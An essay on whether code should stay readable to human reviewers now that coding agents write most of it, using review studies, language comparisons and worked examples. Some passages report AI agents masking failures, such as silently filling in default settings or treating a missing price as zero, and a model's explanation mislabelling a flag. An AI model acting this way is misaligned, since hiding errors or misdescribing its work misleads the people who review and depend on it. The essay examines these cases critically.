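# Whether Code Must Stay Readable to Human Reviewers When AI Agents Write Most of It

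## What code review is for and what makes code readable

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before the change becomes part of it. Most software companies and most large open-source projects do this routinely. Until recently, one programmer wrote the change and a colleague read it. Now a large and growing share of changes comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. Programmers now spend more of their time checking code they did not write.

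This has started a dispute about programming languages. One side argues that if people mostly read code and rarely write it, teams should choose languages that are easy for people to read and check. The other side argues that human readability matters less and less because agents can explain, test and repair code that nobody reads. Both arguments depend on assumptions about what reviewers gain from reading code and what makes it easy to read.

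### One small change, from diff to merge

Suppose an online shop's software has a function (a named piece of code that does one job) that takes a list of a product's past prices and returns the latest one. A newly listed product has no prices yet, and its page crashes. A programmer fixes this by adding two lines. The reviewer sees the fix as a diff, a display of the added and removed lines with a little of the surrounding code. In the language Python it looks like this:

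```diff
 def last_price(prices):
+    if not prices:
+        return None
     last = len(prices) - 1
     return prices[last]
```

The plus signs mark the new lines. If the list is empty, the function now returns `None`, which means "no value" in Python. Otherwise, as before, it counts the prices, subtracts one because Python numbers list items from zero, and returns the item at that position.

The review then follows much the same course everywhere. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) divides it into two phases. In the first phase, the author bundles the changed code with a description, someone picks suitable reviewers, and the reviewers get a notification. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, this bundle is called a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review and merging into a project. In the second phase, each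 reviewer compares the new code with the old, writes comments and discusses them with the author. The change is then accepted, rejected or sent back for rework, which starts another round.

In the shop's case, the two new lines look fine, and a hurried reviewer would accept them. A more careful reviewer would ask what happens to that `None`. Another line in the program may multiply the latest price by a quantity, and in Python multiplying `None` by a number also causes a crash. The diff doesn't include that line because the author didn't change it, so the reviewer has to remember it or look for it. If she spots the problem, she leaves a comment. The author then changes the other line so that the page shows "no price yet", the reviewer approves, and the author merges the change into the shared copy of the code.

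Modern code review is much lighter than the "code inspection" that Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Review is now informal, runs through a tool, and lets the author and reviewer work at different times. Reviewers are also largely free to decide how closely to examine the code.

### What reviewers want and what they find

The best-known evidence on what review achieves comes from a 2013 study at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. Bacchelli and Bird compared what people there hoped to get from review with what they got. They watched 17 developers and testers carry out real reviews and interviewed them, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from the company's review tool by topic.

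Finding defects was the top reason for code review, ranked first by 44% of programmers and 44% of managers. Improving the code was close behind, ranked first by 39% of programmers. This includes making code more readable and consistent and removing dead code, none of which affects whether the program works. Lower-ranked reasons were finding better solutions, spreading knowledge, keeping up with colleagues' work, and sharing ownership so that more than one person knows each part of the system. Some managers also wanted to make sure nobody could change the code in secret.

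Of the 570 comments, however, only 78 (14%) were about defects. Most of those were about small logic errors, such as a forgotten corner case (the empty price list would be one), and five were about security. The largest group, 165 comments (29%), was about code improvements, and 52 of those were about readability. The second-largest group was questions and answers about what a change was for.

Counting review comments can understate how much review does to prevent bugs. A count gives a remark on spacing the same weight as a remark that prevents an outage, and it misses the bugs that authors fix beforehand because they know a colleague will look. Osmani (2026), a software engineer who helps build an AI coding tool, therefore goes further than the data when he writes in *The Code Nobody Reads* that "Review was never mostly about bugs" and that the remaining comments were about things like teaching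 and sharing context. Only 12 comments concerned the transfer of knowledge, though Bacchelli and Bird expected that benefit to leave few written traces. Osmani has a stronger case for another purpose of review, which is to have someone decide that a change ships and be answerable for it. The Microsoft programmers had no occasion to rank that purpose when every author was a person.

Bacchelli and Bird think reviews found so few defects because reviewers often did not understand the change well enough. One tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time." Programmers rated finding defects as the goal that demands the most understanding, well above improving the code. Of respondents, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Reviewers who did not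 know the files tended to comment on surface details. One senior developer recalled reviews in which someone had remarked on the formatting and missed security problems. To understand a change, reviewers read the description, ran the code, sent emails and quite often walked over to ask the author.

The study covered one company in 2012, where people wrote all the code, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The explanation matters more here than the 14%. If reviewers miss bugs because they don't understand the code, anything that helps them understand it faster should help them find more. Readable code could do this, as could a good description of the change or choosing a reviewer who already knows the files.

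### What "readable" runs together

Readability is how easily a person can work out from the text of a program what it does. People who argue about it often mean different things. Here is the shop's repaired function again, this time in Rust, a newer language that programmers often choose where both speed and safety matter:

```rust
fn last_price(prices: &[u32]) -> Option<u32> {
    if prices.is_empty() { return None; }
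    let last = prices.len() - 1;
    Some(prices[last])
}
```

The Rust version has five lines, like the Python version, and uses the same names and the same steps in the same order. Any difference in how easy they are to follow comes from the languages' syntax and rules. This part of readability is language readability. Rust needs braces and semicolons. It also makes the author state on the first line that `prices` is a list of whole numbers (`u32`) and that the result is an `Option`, meaning either a number or nothing. The `&` means that the function only borrows the list. A newcomer will probably find the Python version easier to follow.

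But a programmer can spoil the Python without leaving Python:

```python
def f(x):
    return x[len(x) - 1] if x else None
```

This version does the same job in the same language, but the reader can no longer tell that the function has anything to do with prices. In any language, the author chooses the names, structure and comments. A reviewer can ask a colleague to improve these, but can hardly ask for a different language. The 52 readability comments at Microsoft were presumably about such choices.

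Readability also depends on the reader. Someone who writes Rust every day understands `Option<u32>` at a glance, and may even prefer it, because the first line of the Python version doesn't show what the list contains or that the result can be missing. It is easy to mistake this familiarity for a property of the language, since a programmer who calls a language readable has often used it for years. A fair comparison of two languages needs readers who know both equally well, or neither.

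The Rust version has another advantage that has little to do with readability. The line elsewhere that multiplied the latest price by a quantity would not compile in Rust, because the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, does not allow a number to be multiplied by a value that may be missing. The author would have run into the problem before any reviewer saw the change. Reviewability is how easily a reviewer can establish that a change is correct, whether by reading or with the help of machine checks, so code in one language can be harder to read than code in another but easier to review.

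This check is static typing. Before the program runs, a tool, usually the compiler, checks that the code uses each value only in ways allowed by its type, or declared kind. Rust, Go and Java work this way. Python by default detects such mistakes only when the faulty line runs, though programmers can add type declarations and run a separate checker. Type checking catches mismatches between parts of a program, but it doesn't check whether the program serves its purpose. For example, a version of `last_price` that returned the first price would pass every type check.

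Memory safety is a language's guarantee that programs cannot read or write memory they should not access. If the original function, without the fix, is given an empty list, Python and Rust both stop with an error. In C, an older language without this guarantee, the equivalent code can return whatever data lies just before the list in memory, and the program may carry on with a nonsensical price. Attackers exploit mistakes of this kind to steal data or take over machines. Reviewers of C have to look for them at every such access, while reviewers of Rust can leave most of that checking to the language and concentrate on the few passages marked `unsafe`, where the compiler's guarantee no longer covers everything.

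Nearly all modern programming languages are designed partly for human readers. Thoughtworks' *In the age of AI coding code quality still matters* recalls that early programmers worked in assembly, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and that higher-level languages arose because people could barely follow large assembly programs. A few designers went further and put the reader first. The committee behind COBOL, a business language from 1960, used English words so that people outside programming could follow the code, as in `ADD TAX TO PRICE GIVING TOTAL`. In the 1983 reference manual for Ada, which the US Department of Defense commissioned for its own systems, the designers state that they favoured "program readability over ease of writing". Python's official style guide starts from the observation that people read code much more often than they write it, and Google's engineers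 designed Go for large teams and codebases. These examples show what the designers intended, but not whether reviewers of COBOL or Ada found more bugs.

### How much code agents write

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experiments. Google's *Cloud Next ’26* (2026) reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, all of it approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's figure covers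 all AI-generated code, so it may include completions that engineers accepted while typing. For OpenAI, the evidence is about how many people use AI, not how much code it writes. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), found that nearly everyone at the company works with its agent, Codex.

Elsewhere the share is closer to half. Between May and July 2026, the toolmaker JetBrains asked over 15,000 professional developers how they had produced the previous month's code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports averages of 47% written entirely by agents, 38% written with some AI help and 27% written by hand. These add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints; scaled down to 100%, the agents' share would be about 42%. The figures are self-reported and vary widely between developers, about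 22% of whom leave more than four fifths of their code to agents. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript reported 54–55% agent-written code, and those working in Python or Java 48–51%. C and C++ programmers used agents least and still wrote 38% of their code by hand. The languages themselves may not be the cause of these differences, since people use them for different kinds of software.

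GitHub's data measure the share of pull requests that begin with an agent's draft. That share rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, when there were 110 million such requests, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true share is probably higher. But a pull request may contain three lines or three thousand, so these figures don't show what share of the code agents write. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that 87% of agents' requests change more than one file, which usually gives reviewers more to look at, compared with 79% of other requests.

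The volume of code is already straining reviewers. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in data from 718 firms that reviews take longer and involve more comments after a firm adopts coding agents, and that a larger share of changes needs revision.

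## The case that reviewers need readable languages

Language designers often have to choose between code that is quick to write and code that is easy to follow. Many favoured quick writing because typing was laborious, as Ronacher (2026) points out in *A Language For Agents*. Typing costs an agent almost nothing, so the old bargain looks worse than it did. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, is one of several programmers and language designers who have drawn conclusions from this. Put together, their argument runs:

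1. Agents make code cheap to write.
2. People remain responsible for the code they ship, so they must be able to understand it.
3. Checking code therefore becomes the bottleneck, the step that limits how fast a team can deliver.
4. Some languages make code easier to check than others.
5. So the choice of language matters more than it did when people wrote the code.

Few people who have used an agent will dispute that code is now easy to produce. A programmer in threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* (2026) describes a non-critical feature that seemed simple but came to 50,000 lines.

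The claim about responsibility is harder to defend. Applied Go's *The Best Language for AI-Assisted Coding Is…* states the usual view, that developers answer for what they ship whether they or an agent wrote it. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, goes further, telling Zicari in *Beyond the AI Hype* (2025) that if people stop reading and reviewing code, "we risk losing control of our existence completely". Ronacher argues more cautiously in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that if machines cannot be accountable, people need to understand what the machines produce. He also notes that in the textile mills of the industrial revolution, individual weavers stopped answering for bad cloth, and the factory replaced it instead. A software company could similarly answer for its code without anyone in particular understanding it, though Ronacher says it isn't clear how that would come about.

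Evidence from outside Anthropic also shows that checking has become the bottleneck. Osmani, in *Own the Outer Loop*, cites June 2026 research in which GitLab, a code-hosting company, identified review and validation as the bottleneck. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting in February. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026), in *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, add that more people, including marketing staff and chief executives, now produce code, while the same engineers have to maintain it. Overloaded engineers then skip reviews or approve changes with little scrutiny.

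Ease of review matters more in choosing a language when agents write the code, mostly because review then takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and one hour to review. A language that cuts review time by a fifth saves 12 minutes out of seven hours, or about 3%. If an agent writes the same change in ten minutes, the same saving is 12 minutes out of 70, or about 17%. A team that accepted a hard-to-review language because it was pleasant to write loses most of its reason for using it when agents do the writing.

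Advocates disagree mainly about what makes a language easy to check. Some want code that a person can read quickly. Others want more explicit code and a stricter compiler, even if the code is longer.

### Go and easy reading

Cameron Balahan, Google's product manager for Go, and Richard Seroter, Google Cloud's chief evangelist, make the case for easily read code in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering* (2026). They stress that Go has a single format and few ways to express an idea. In a language with a dozen ways to write the same logic, they argue, an agent will mix them, and the reviewer will exhaust herself working out what each one means.

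The shop's function that returns a product's latest price shows what they have in mind. In Python, an agent could write its body in any of these ways:

```python
return prices[-1] if prices else None

return next(reversed(prices), None)

try:
    return prices[-1]
except IndexError:
    return None
```

All three are correct, but a reviewer who meets them in different files has to work out each time that they do the same job. Go has no one-line `if`–`else` expression and no shorthand for counting from the end of a list, so most Go programmers would write something close to this:

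```go
func lastPrice(prices []int) (int, bool) {
	if len(prices) == 0 {
		return 0, false
	}
	return prices[len(prices)-1], true
}
```

The function returns the price and a flag that is `true` if there was a price. Go also comes with a formatter, gofmt, which sets the spacing and layout. Balahan and Seroter say that this makes code from senior engineers, junior engineers and agents look alike, and that a reviewer can more quickly spot an invented function call, a logic flaw or a security hole.

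Of these, the security hole is perhaps their best example. If every function that changes an order starts by checking the user's permission in the same three lines, a function without those lines stands out. The invented function call is a weaker example. Agents do sometimes call functions that don't exist, but Balahan and Seroter themselves point out that such code won't compile in Go. The compiler catches the error, so the reviewer doesn't have to. Uniformity could either help or hinder a reviewer looking for logic flaws. It removes distractions, but it also removes clues, because the formatter makes careless code look as tidy as careful code.

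Balahan and Seroter are promoting their own language, and they give no measurements of review, such as the number of bugs found or the time taken. Their claim that reviewers find problems faster is a plausible prediction based on the language's design.

### Explicit code and strict checks

Ronacher's complaint is about information that the code leaves out. Many modern languages infer types, so the author doesn't have to write them down. In Rust, a line elsewhere in the shop's program could take either of these forms:

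```rust
let price = last_price(&history);
let price: Option<u32> = last_price(&history);
```

The compiler checks both lines equally strictly, but only the second shows a reader that the price may be missing. The author can find this out from her editor, which usually runs a tool that works out types, but a reviewer reading the diff on a web page often has no such help. Ronacher finds this frustrating in pull requests and thinks people may want longer code if it leaves less room for doubt during review.

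Java's designers faced the same question before agents existed. The guidelines that Marks (2018) wrote in *Local Variable Type Inference* say that code should ideally be clear from a patch alone, without an editor's help. He gives an example in which someone wants to remove duplicates from a list:

```diff
-var items = new ArrayList<Item>();
+var items = new HashSet<Item>();
```

Java infers the type of a variable declared with `var`, so an author can replace an `ArrayList` with a `HashSet` without changing a declared type. This causes a bug if the program, a hundred lines further down and outside the diff, adds an item that it must process last, because a `HashSet` doesn't keep its items in order. If the author had declared the variable as a `List`, she would also have had to change `List` to `Set`, and might then have looked for code that relied on the order, though Marks admits that she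 might not have. A reviewer can see `HashSet` either way, so a declared type would help the author here more than the reviewer. Marks also warns that written-out types can be clutter that crowds out more useful information, and he prefers to fix this bug by keeping the declaration close to where the program uses the variable.

Ronacher would like functions to declare their side effects too, meaning whatever they use or change beyond their inputs and result, such as the clock or a database. He has experimented with markers for this. In his example, a function issues a login token, a piece of data that proves who a user is until it expires:

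```text
fn issue(sub: UserId, scopes: []Scope) -> Token
    needs { time, rng }
```

The first line shows that the function takes a user and a list of permissions and returns a token. The second lists the current time and a random number generator (`rng`) as things it needs. A reviewer can tell from the second line, without reading further, that two calls with the same user and permissions may produce different tokens. If the tools catch every undeclared effect, the reviewer also knows that the function doesn't touch the database, so some other code must keep a record of the tokens if the shop wants to be able to cancel them.

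The marker also gives her a reason to ask whether the function draws a random number. The body sets the token to expire 24 hours from now, which explains `time`, but nothing in it visibly draws a random number. Creating a `Token` may do so out of sight, or the marker may be out of date. The answer matters because login tokens usually need a part that an attacker can't guess.

The reviewer can't tell from the marker whether 24 hours is the right lifetime. Ronacher's accompanying test wouldn't help much either, because it freezes the clock at 11 p.m. on 6 February 2026 and checks only that the token expires after that. A lifetime of one second or one century would pass.

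The marker is most useful when something changes. Suppose an agent edits a helper function that `issue` calls, and the helper now writes to the database. In Ronacher's scheme, the tools warn about every caller that lacks the new marker, and the code formatter adds it. The diff then includes this:

```diff
 fn issue(sub: UserId, scopes: []Scope) -> Token
-    needs { time, rng }
+    needs { time, rng, db }
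```

In the shop's original bug fix, the line that would crash lay outside the diff. With markers, the affected function appears in the diff even though nobody edited its body. But a change deep in a program could add markers to dozens of functions, which would make the diff noisy. And because the formatter adds markers automatically, a new marker records an effect but doesn't show that anyone approved it. Ronacher recommends markers mainly because they help agents write tests, so their benefit to reviewers is an inference from the design, though Rust's `unsafe` keyword already helps reviewers in a similar way.

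Much of Ronacher's advice is about local reasoning, the ability to judge a piece of code from that piece alone. He praises Go because its programmers normally write `context.Context`, which includes the package name, where other languages allow a bare `Context`. His main concern is again agents, which often work with only a few files loaded, but a reviewer reading a diff is in much the same position. *Programming Languages in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) makes a related case for functional programming, a style in which a function's result depends only on its inputs. A reviewer can then reason about each function much as she would about an equation, without knowing what else the program has done.

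Seemann (2026), in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, goes furthest in favouring strict checking. He argues that programming languages not only make code readable but also make programs portable and let tools analyse them, in reply to people who think agents might as well write machine code if nobody will read it. He asks whether anyone would put an important system on the internet if an agent had written it in C, since testing might persuade people that it works but not that it is secure. He would rather trust a language that rules out whole classes of mistakes, such as using a missing value or handling only some of the possible cases.

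His example is Idris, whose type system can express more than nearly any other language's. He chose it partly because few people can read it. He doesn't expect it to catch on, and he says people who intend to review the code can reasonably pick a language they know. But for code that only machines write, he wants designers to optimise for verification and accept features people would find inconvenient.

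Szymon Teżewski has built such a language, Aver, which he describes in *aver language*. Every function must list its side effects and those of the functions it calls. The checker enforces this rule, and Aver enforces it again when the program runs. There are no loops, exceptions or `if` statements, and most functions carry their own tests. Teżewski says that Aver "is not for writing, it is for reading", and he finds it hard to write.

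### Easy to read, hard to check

Code is easy to read if a person can quickly form an idea of what it does, and easy to check if they can quickly find out whether that idea is right. The two often go together, but terse code can be easy to read and still hard to check.

Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, is known for terse code. In *DHH's new way of writing code (2026)*, its creator, David Heinemeier Hansson, says Rails suits agents because it takes few tokens, the chunks of text that AI models process. He also says it still matters whether people can read and verify the result, but adds that these advantages may not last. *Rails is built for AI*, on the project's website, also promotes "expressive code" and smaller edits.

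In Rails, the shop could work out the cost of an order like this:

```ruby
product.prices.last.amount * quantity
```

This line is close to English, but it crashes if the product is new and has no price yet. It may also query the database, although nothing in it shows that. And unless someone has specified an order, Rails sorts the prices by record number, so if staff entered old prices late, the "last" one isn't the latest. A reviewer could read the line in two seconds and miss all of this. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro warn against this sort of hidden behaviour, and one of their examples is tools that let programmers use a database without writing queries.

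Go avoids most of these surprises, but its compiler lets other mistakes through. The table shows what happens in each language if the author forgets that a new product has no price.

| Language | Code | Result for a product with no price |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | `product.prices.last.amount * quantity` | The page crashes |
| Go | `price, _ := lastPrice(history)`, then `price * quantity` | The order costs nothing |
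| Rust | `last_price(&history) * quantity` | The program doesn't compile |

In the Go version, the underscore discards the flag that shows whether there was a price. The code is plain and correctly formatted, but it lets the shop charge nothing for an item that has no price.

Rust's compiler catches the mistake, but the author or an agent still has to choose a fix. Adding `.unwrap_or(0)` makes the program compile but treats a missing price as zero, so the goods are free again. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro say an agent may do something similar when a program can't read its settings file, filling in default settings so that the program can carry on. In their scenario, the team discovers the mistake two hours later, after the program has written incorrect records to the database. Strict checking still helps the reviewer, because the zero is now in the diff, where she can ask about it.

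Strictness also makes code harder to read. Steve Francia, who used to lead the Go product at Google, argues in *Why TypeScript 7.0 Was Rewritten in Go* (2026) that the notation behind Rust's safety guarantees makes it less readable than Go, which usually has a single obvious way to do something. Van Rossum sees no need for stricter rules in Python. He considers type declarations essential in programs of more than about 10,000 lines, but told GitHub in *Why developers still flock to Python* that Python's optional ones are "plenty".

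The programmers who build Rust itself know the limits of strict checking. Five of the project's teams adopted a policy, which Nelson (2026) explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, that restricts the use of AI-written code in the project's main repository. The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* gives reviewers a rule of thumb for doubtful cases: allow no such code in parts of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong". The compiler is largely written in Rust, so it gets all of Rust's checks, but those checks can't establish that it applies the language's rules correctly.

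### What the argument leaves to measure

The claim that people are responsible for code is legal and moral, so no experiment will settle it. Whether they have to read the code to meet that responsibility is partly an empirical question, because it depends on how well other safeguards work. The other premises are entirely empirical, and there is already good evidence that agents have made code easier to produce and that review is slowing teams down.

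The claim that some languages make checking easier has much less evidence behind it. Its advocates use similar reasoning to recommend different languages, often their own. Google's staff recommend Go, and Hansson recommends Rails. The company Modular argues in *Do LLMs eliminate the need for programming languages* that people need readable languages to approve generated code, and recommends its own language, Mojo. In *Why Rust is the Ideal Language for Vibe-Coding*, Szoke (2026), who maintains Rust software at the company Sentry, stresses the constraints that Rust's compiler enforces. They can't all be right about which language is best, and none reports a test with reviewers.

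Such a test would give reviewers equivalent changes, containing deliberately planted bugs, in two languages they know equally well. It would measure how many bugs they found and how long they took. It would also have to count the bugs each compiler caught before review, or it would measure only readability. Google's figures on Rust in Android are closer to such a test than any evidence the advocates offer. Even a clear difference would not prove that language choice matters more than before. A team might gain more from smaller changes or better tests, and switching languages is expensive.

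Ronacher has since cast doubt on the conclusion. In *Fast and Hard Code* (2026), written six months after his case for new languages, he says AI makes language choice "much less consequential" because agents can write in languages their users have never learned. He is talking mainly about writing code, so he could still hold that the choice matters for review. But developers who ship code in a language they don't know can hardly review it by reading. Teżewski is partly in that position, because agents built Aver's interpreter in Rust and he says he can't verify all the Rust they wrote. He still benefits from the Rust compiler's checks. Seemann's case for strict checking would therefore still hold even if people stopped reading code, while Google's case for easy reading would be much weaker.

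## The case that agents make readable code unnecessary

Some programmers think that people will soon stop reading code, if they haven't already. Ball (2026), in *What I believe about the future of software development*, predicts that code review will die, then says it already has. He expects that people won't be able to find a bug in a model's code in a reasonable time, so they will review only how the parts of a system fit together. He also sees no proof that "good code" will matter, because people usually define it by what they find easy and cheap to work with. Mortimer (reported in InfoQ, 2026) objects to line-by-line review because there is too much code. He would rely on very detailed tests and automated reviews, and have an agent watch a running system's alerts and propose repairs.

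Predictions like these draw on four arguments, and a person can accept one without accepting the others. The first is that agents can explain any code to anyone who asks. The second is that people can test a program without understanding its insides. The third is that people don't read compiler output, so they shouldn't need to read an agent's output either. The fourth is that writing code for human readers isn't worth the effort.

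### Explanation on demand

Geoffrey Huntley, an engineer who hasn't written code by hand for two years, argues in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable* (2026) that human needs shaped most of computing. Computers have consoles, for example, because mainframes had human operators. Once people stop writing, reading or operating something, designers can reconsider the parts they built for people. People still need to understand what their software does, but Huntley thinks they can ask an AI.

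He demonstrates this with a short function in Haskell, a language that many programmers find hard to learn. He obscured it on purpose by giving everything one-letter names, so it consists of lines like this:

```haskell
| x > y     = let (a, b) = p (x:xs) in (False, y:b)
```

Huntley suggests pasting the function into an AI model and asking for an explanation fit for a child, with Python as a reference. According to the answer he prints, the function puts a string's letters in alphabetical order by reversing the string, then going through it repeatedly and moving smaller letters ahead of bigger ones until nothing moves. The answer also includes a Python version with helpful names such as `flip` and `tidy_up`. Someone who has never seen Haskell can learn in a minute roughly what the function does, which once took help from a colleague or a weekend with a textbook.

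The details are less reliable. Here, slightly shortened, is the Python function that goes through the letters once:

```python
def one_pass(letters):
    """... Also report whether anything moved."""
    if len(letters) <= 1:
        return True, letters
    first, second, rest = letters[0], letters[1], letters[2:]
    if first > second:
        moved, after = one_pass(first + rest)
        return False, second + after
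    moved, after = one_pass(second + rest)
    return moved, first + after
```

The text in triple quotes is a docstring, a description for human readers that doesn't affect what the function does. The function returns a flag, either `True` or `False`, and the letters after one pass. According to the docstring, the flag indicates whether anything moved.

Given "ba", the function compares the two letters, which are in the wrong order. It puts "a" first and calls itself on the remaining "b". A single letter needs no sorting, so the inner call returns `True` and "b". The outer call ignores this `True` and returns `False` with "ab". Given "ab", the letters are already in order, so the function calls itself on "b" and returns the inner call's `True`.

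| Input | Letters returned | Did a letter move? | Flag returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" | "ab" | Yes | `False` |
| "ab" | "ab" | No | `True` |

The flag means the opposite of what the model wrote in the docstring. The program still sorts correctly because `tidy_up`, the function that repeats the passes, calls the same flag `done` and stops when it is `True`. So the model gave one value two names with opposite meanings. The Haskell code calls the flag `y` in one place and `a` in another. Those names are useless to a reader but not false, so the model introduced the mistake when it explained the code.

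It could do harm later. Suppose a programmer trusts the docstring and writes a loop that makes passes until nothing moves:

```python
moved = True
while moved:
    moved, letters = one_pass(letters)
```

This loop stops after one pass on "cba", leaving "bac", which isn't in order, and it runs forever on "abc", which is already sorted.

The model's plain-English summary has problems too. Computers compare letters by their numeric codes, which put every capital before every small letter, so the function turns "aB" into "Ba", which most people wouldn't call alphabetical order. The summary also includes the step that flips the string without mentioning that it is pointless, since the sorting that follows gives the same result from any starting order. This omission isn't exactly an error, because Huntley had asked for an explanation and not a review, but a reviewer would want to know.

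An explanation is therefore a second text that someone has to check against the first. A machine could do part of this by running the Haskell and the Python on thousands of short strings and confirming that the results match. They would match every time even though the docstring is wrong, because the docstring doesn't affect the results. A reader has to notice the error, and here she can do so only because the explanation contains code she can read.

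In *Fragments*, Martin Fowler (2026), a well-known author on software design, notes that the model explained code by writing more code. This suggests to him that code still has a role, but that the AI needn't store a program in the form it shows people. He compares this to projectional editing, in which a tool stores a program in one form and lets the programmer edit it in another. On that view, a team could store Haskell and read Python, and a readable language would still matter, but only for the copy that people see. However, a model can get the translation wrong, because it composes it rather than following fixed rules as a projectional editor does.

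Explanations are still useful. Programmers also write false comments or forget to update true ones, and someone reading the obscured Haskell unaided would probably make worse mistakes than the model did. Huntley's method works for learning roughly what a program does, but it isn't enough for approving a change, because a reviewer who relies on the explanation alone hasn't seen the program itself.

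### Programs as objects to test

Huntley assumes that people will at least be able to follow an explanation. Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks they will be unable to understand much future code. In *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026), a republished essay, he argues that agents write tidy functions with sensible names only because they learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but then trained by playing millions of games against themselves and now make moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit likewise expects coding models to find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly" once developers train them to optimise as well as imitate.

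Programs would then become what Shavit calls "algorithmic objects". People could observe and test their behaviour, as they do with physical objects, but looking inside would take great effort and might not teach them much. Computer science would come to resemble a natural science. AI tools would establish whether a program was correct, fast and safe, and people would trust the tools. Shavit thinks this is closer to present practice than it seems, since managers already trust programmers to do and test their work, and ask them to fix whatever breaks. He adds that, unlike a human programmer, the AI that wrote the code is always available to analyse or change it, so nobody has to add comments or make the code clear for later maintainers.

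The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn from who won because the game has fixed rules and a clear result, but an online shop has no such score. Companies that train models can reward code that passes tests or runs quickly, and such code may well become stranger, but whatever they forget to measure may get worse. They could also reward readability, so if code becomes unreadable, that will be partly because they didn't think readability was worth preserving.

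Testing also works better on physical objects than on programs. A bridge that holds a ten-tonne lorry will hold a nine-tonne one, so engineers can learn a lot from a few tests. Programs offer no such assurance. Suppose the function that works out the cost of an order in the shop contains these lines, which someone left in after an experiment:

```python
if quantity == 1000:
    return 0
```

Orders of 999 and 1,001 items cost the right amount, but an order of 1,000 is free. A test that tries 10,000 random quantities between 1 and 100,000 has about a one in ten chance of hitting the faulty one. Anyone who reads the function will probably see the problem at once. An AI reviewer might see it too, so the example shows only that a person or a tool should inspect the code, which Shavit could accept. His proposal then depends on how good the AI tools are, which has to be measured.

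Shavit tells a story about farmers who weigh a pig by carefully balancing it against rocks on a scale, then estimating what a rock weighs. He means that people already rely on rough estimates of a programmer's skill. But managers and colleagues form those estimates partly by reading the programmer's code over the years. If nobody can read what an agent writes, they will have to judge the agent, and the tools that check it, by results alone.

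People can sometimes trust a text that nobody understands. For example, *Was software just always too complex for humans?* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes 17 million lines of AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as certified correct. But mathematicians had agreed exactly what that proof had to establish, and few software teams have agreed that exactly on what their code must do.

Even if an AI programmer can always come back to the code, the agent that returns a year later may be a different model. It will have the reasons behind the code only if someone recorded them. It can read faster than a new employee, but if the original agent left out the comments because no person needed them, both would lack the same information.

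### The comparison with compilers

Compilers long ago replaced hand-written assembly, and almost nobody reads the instructions they produce. Perhaps Python and Rust will also become output that almost nobody reads. Hansson, the creator of Rails, wrote in September that Rust is "a good prompt compilation target for the moment", according to intertwingly's *Pencils Down, Notation Up* (2026). He expects agents to move on to assembly and then to microcode, the instructions inside the processor.

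Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* reports that Stephen Cass, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, also asked whether AI could turn a prompt directly into intermediate code. Other tools would then translate that code for different processors, and programmers would change the software by editing their prompts and generating it again. Cass admits that such programs would be "inscrutable black boxes", but thinks people could divide them into modules and test each one. He expects people to still choose the algorithms and decide how the parts connect.

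The usual reply is that a compiler starts from something precise and an agent doesn't. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to "show each product's latest price on its page". The request leaves at least three questions open:

- Should a product with no price show a message, or should the shop hide it?
- Is the latest price the one with the most recent date, or the one that staff entered last?
- Does a price that takes effect next week count?

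If each question has two possible answers, eight different programs satisfy the request. A compiler doesn't have to choose among them, because the programmer has already settled the questions in the code, knowingly or not. The compiler follows the language's rules, and people can use those rules to work out what the program will do.

A commenter on Slashdot adds that the same version of a compiler produces the same program from the same code every time. An AI model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may produce one of the eight programs today and another tomorrow. If programmers regenerate software whenever they change a prompt, a request to change a button's colour could also change which products have a price. Repeatability alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that always made the same choice would still be making it for the owner, who might never find out.

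Bleecher Snyder (2026) points out in *Claude Is Not a Compiler* that compilers make choices of their own, such as which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, and that most engineers can ignore these choices because they trust the compiler to make them well. But those choices mostly affect a program's speed and memory use. A correct compiler can't decide that goods without a price are free. Bleecher Snyder calls it a "category error" to describe Anthropic's Claude as a compiler, though he means this as praise. He thinks Claude is better than one, partly because he sees great value in working across the layers of a project, from its goals down to its code. He may be right, but an agent that makes decisions about the business as well as the processor gives its users more to check than a compiler does.

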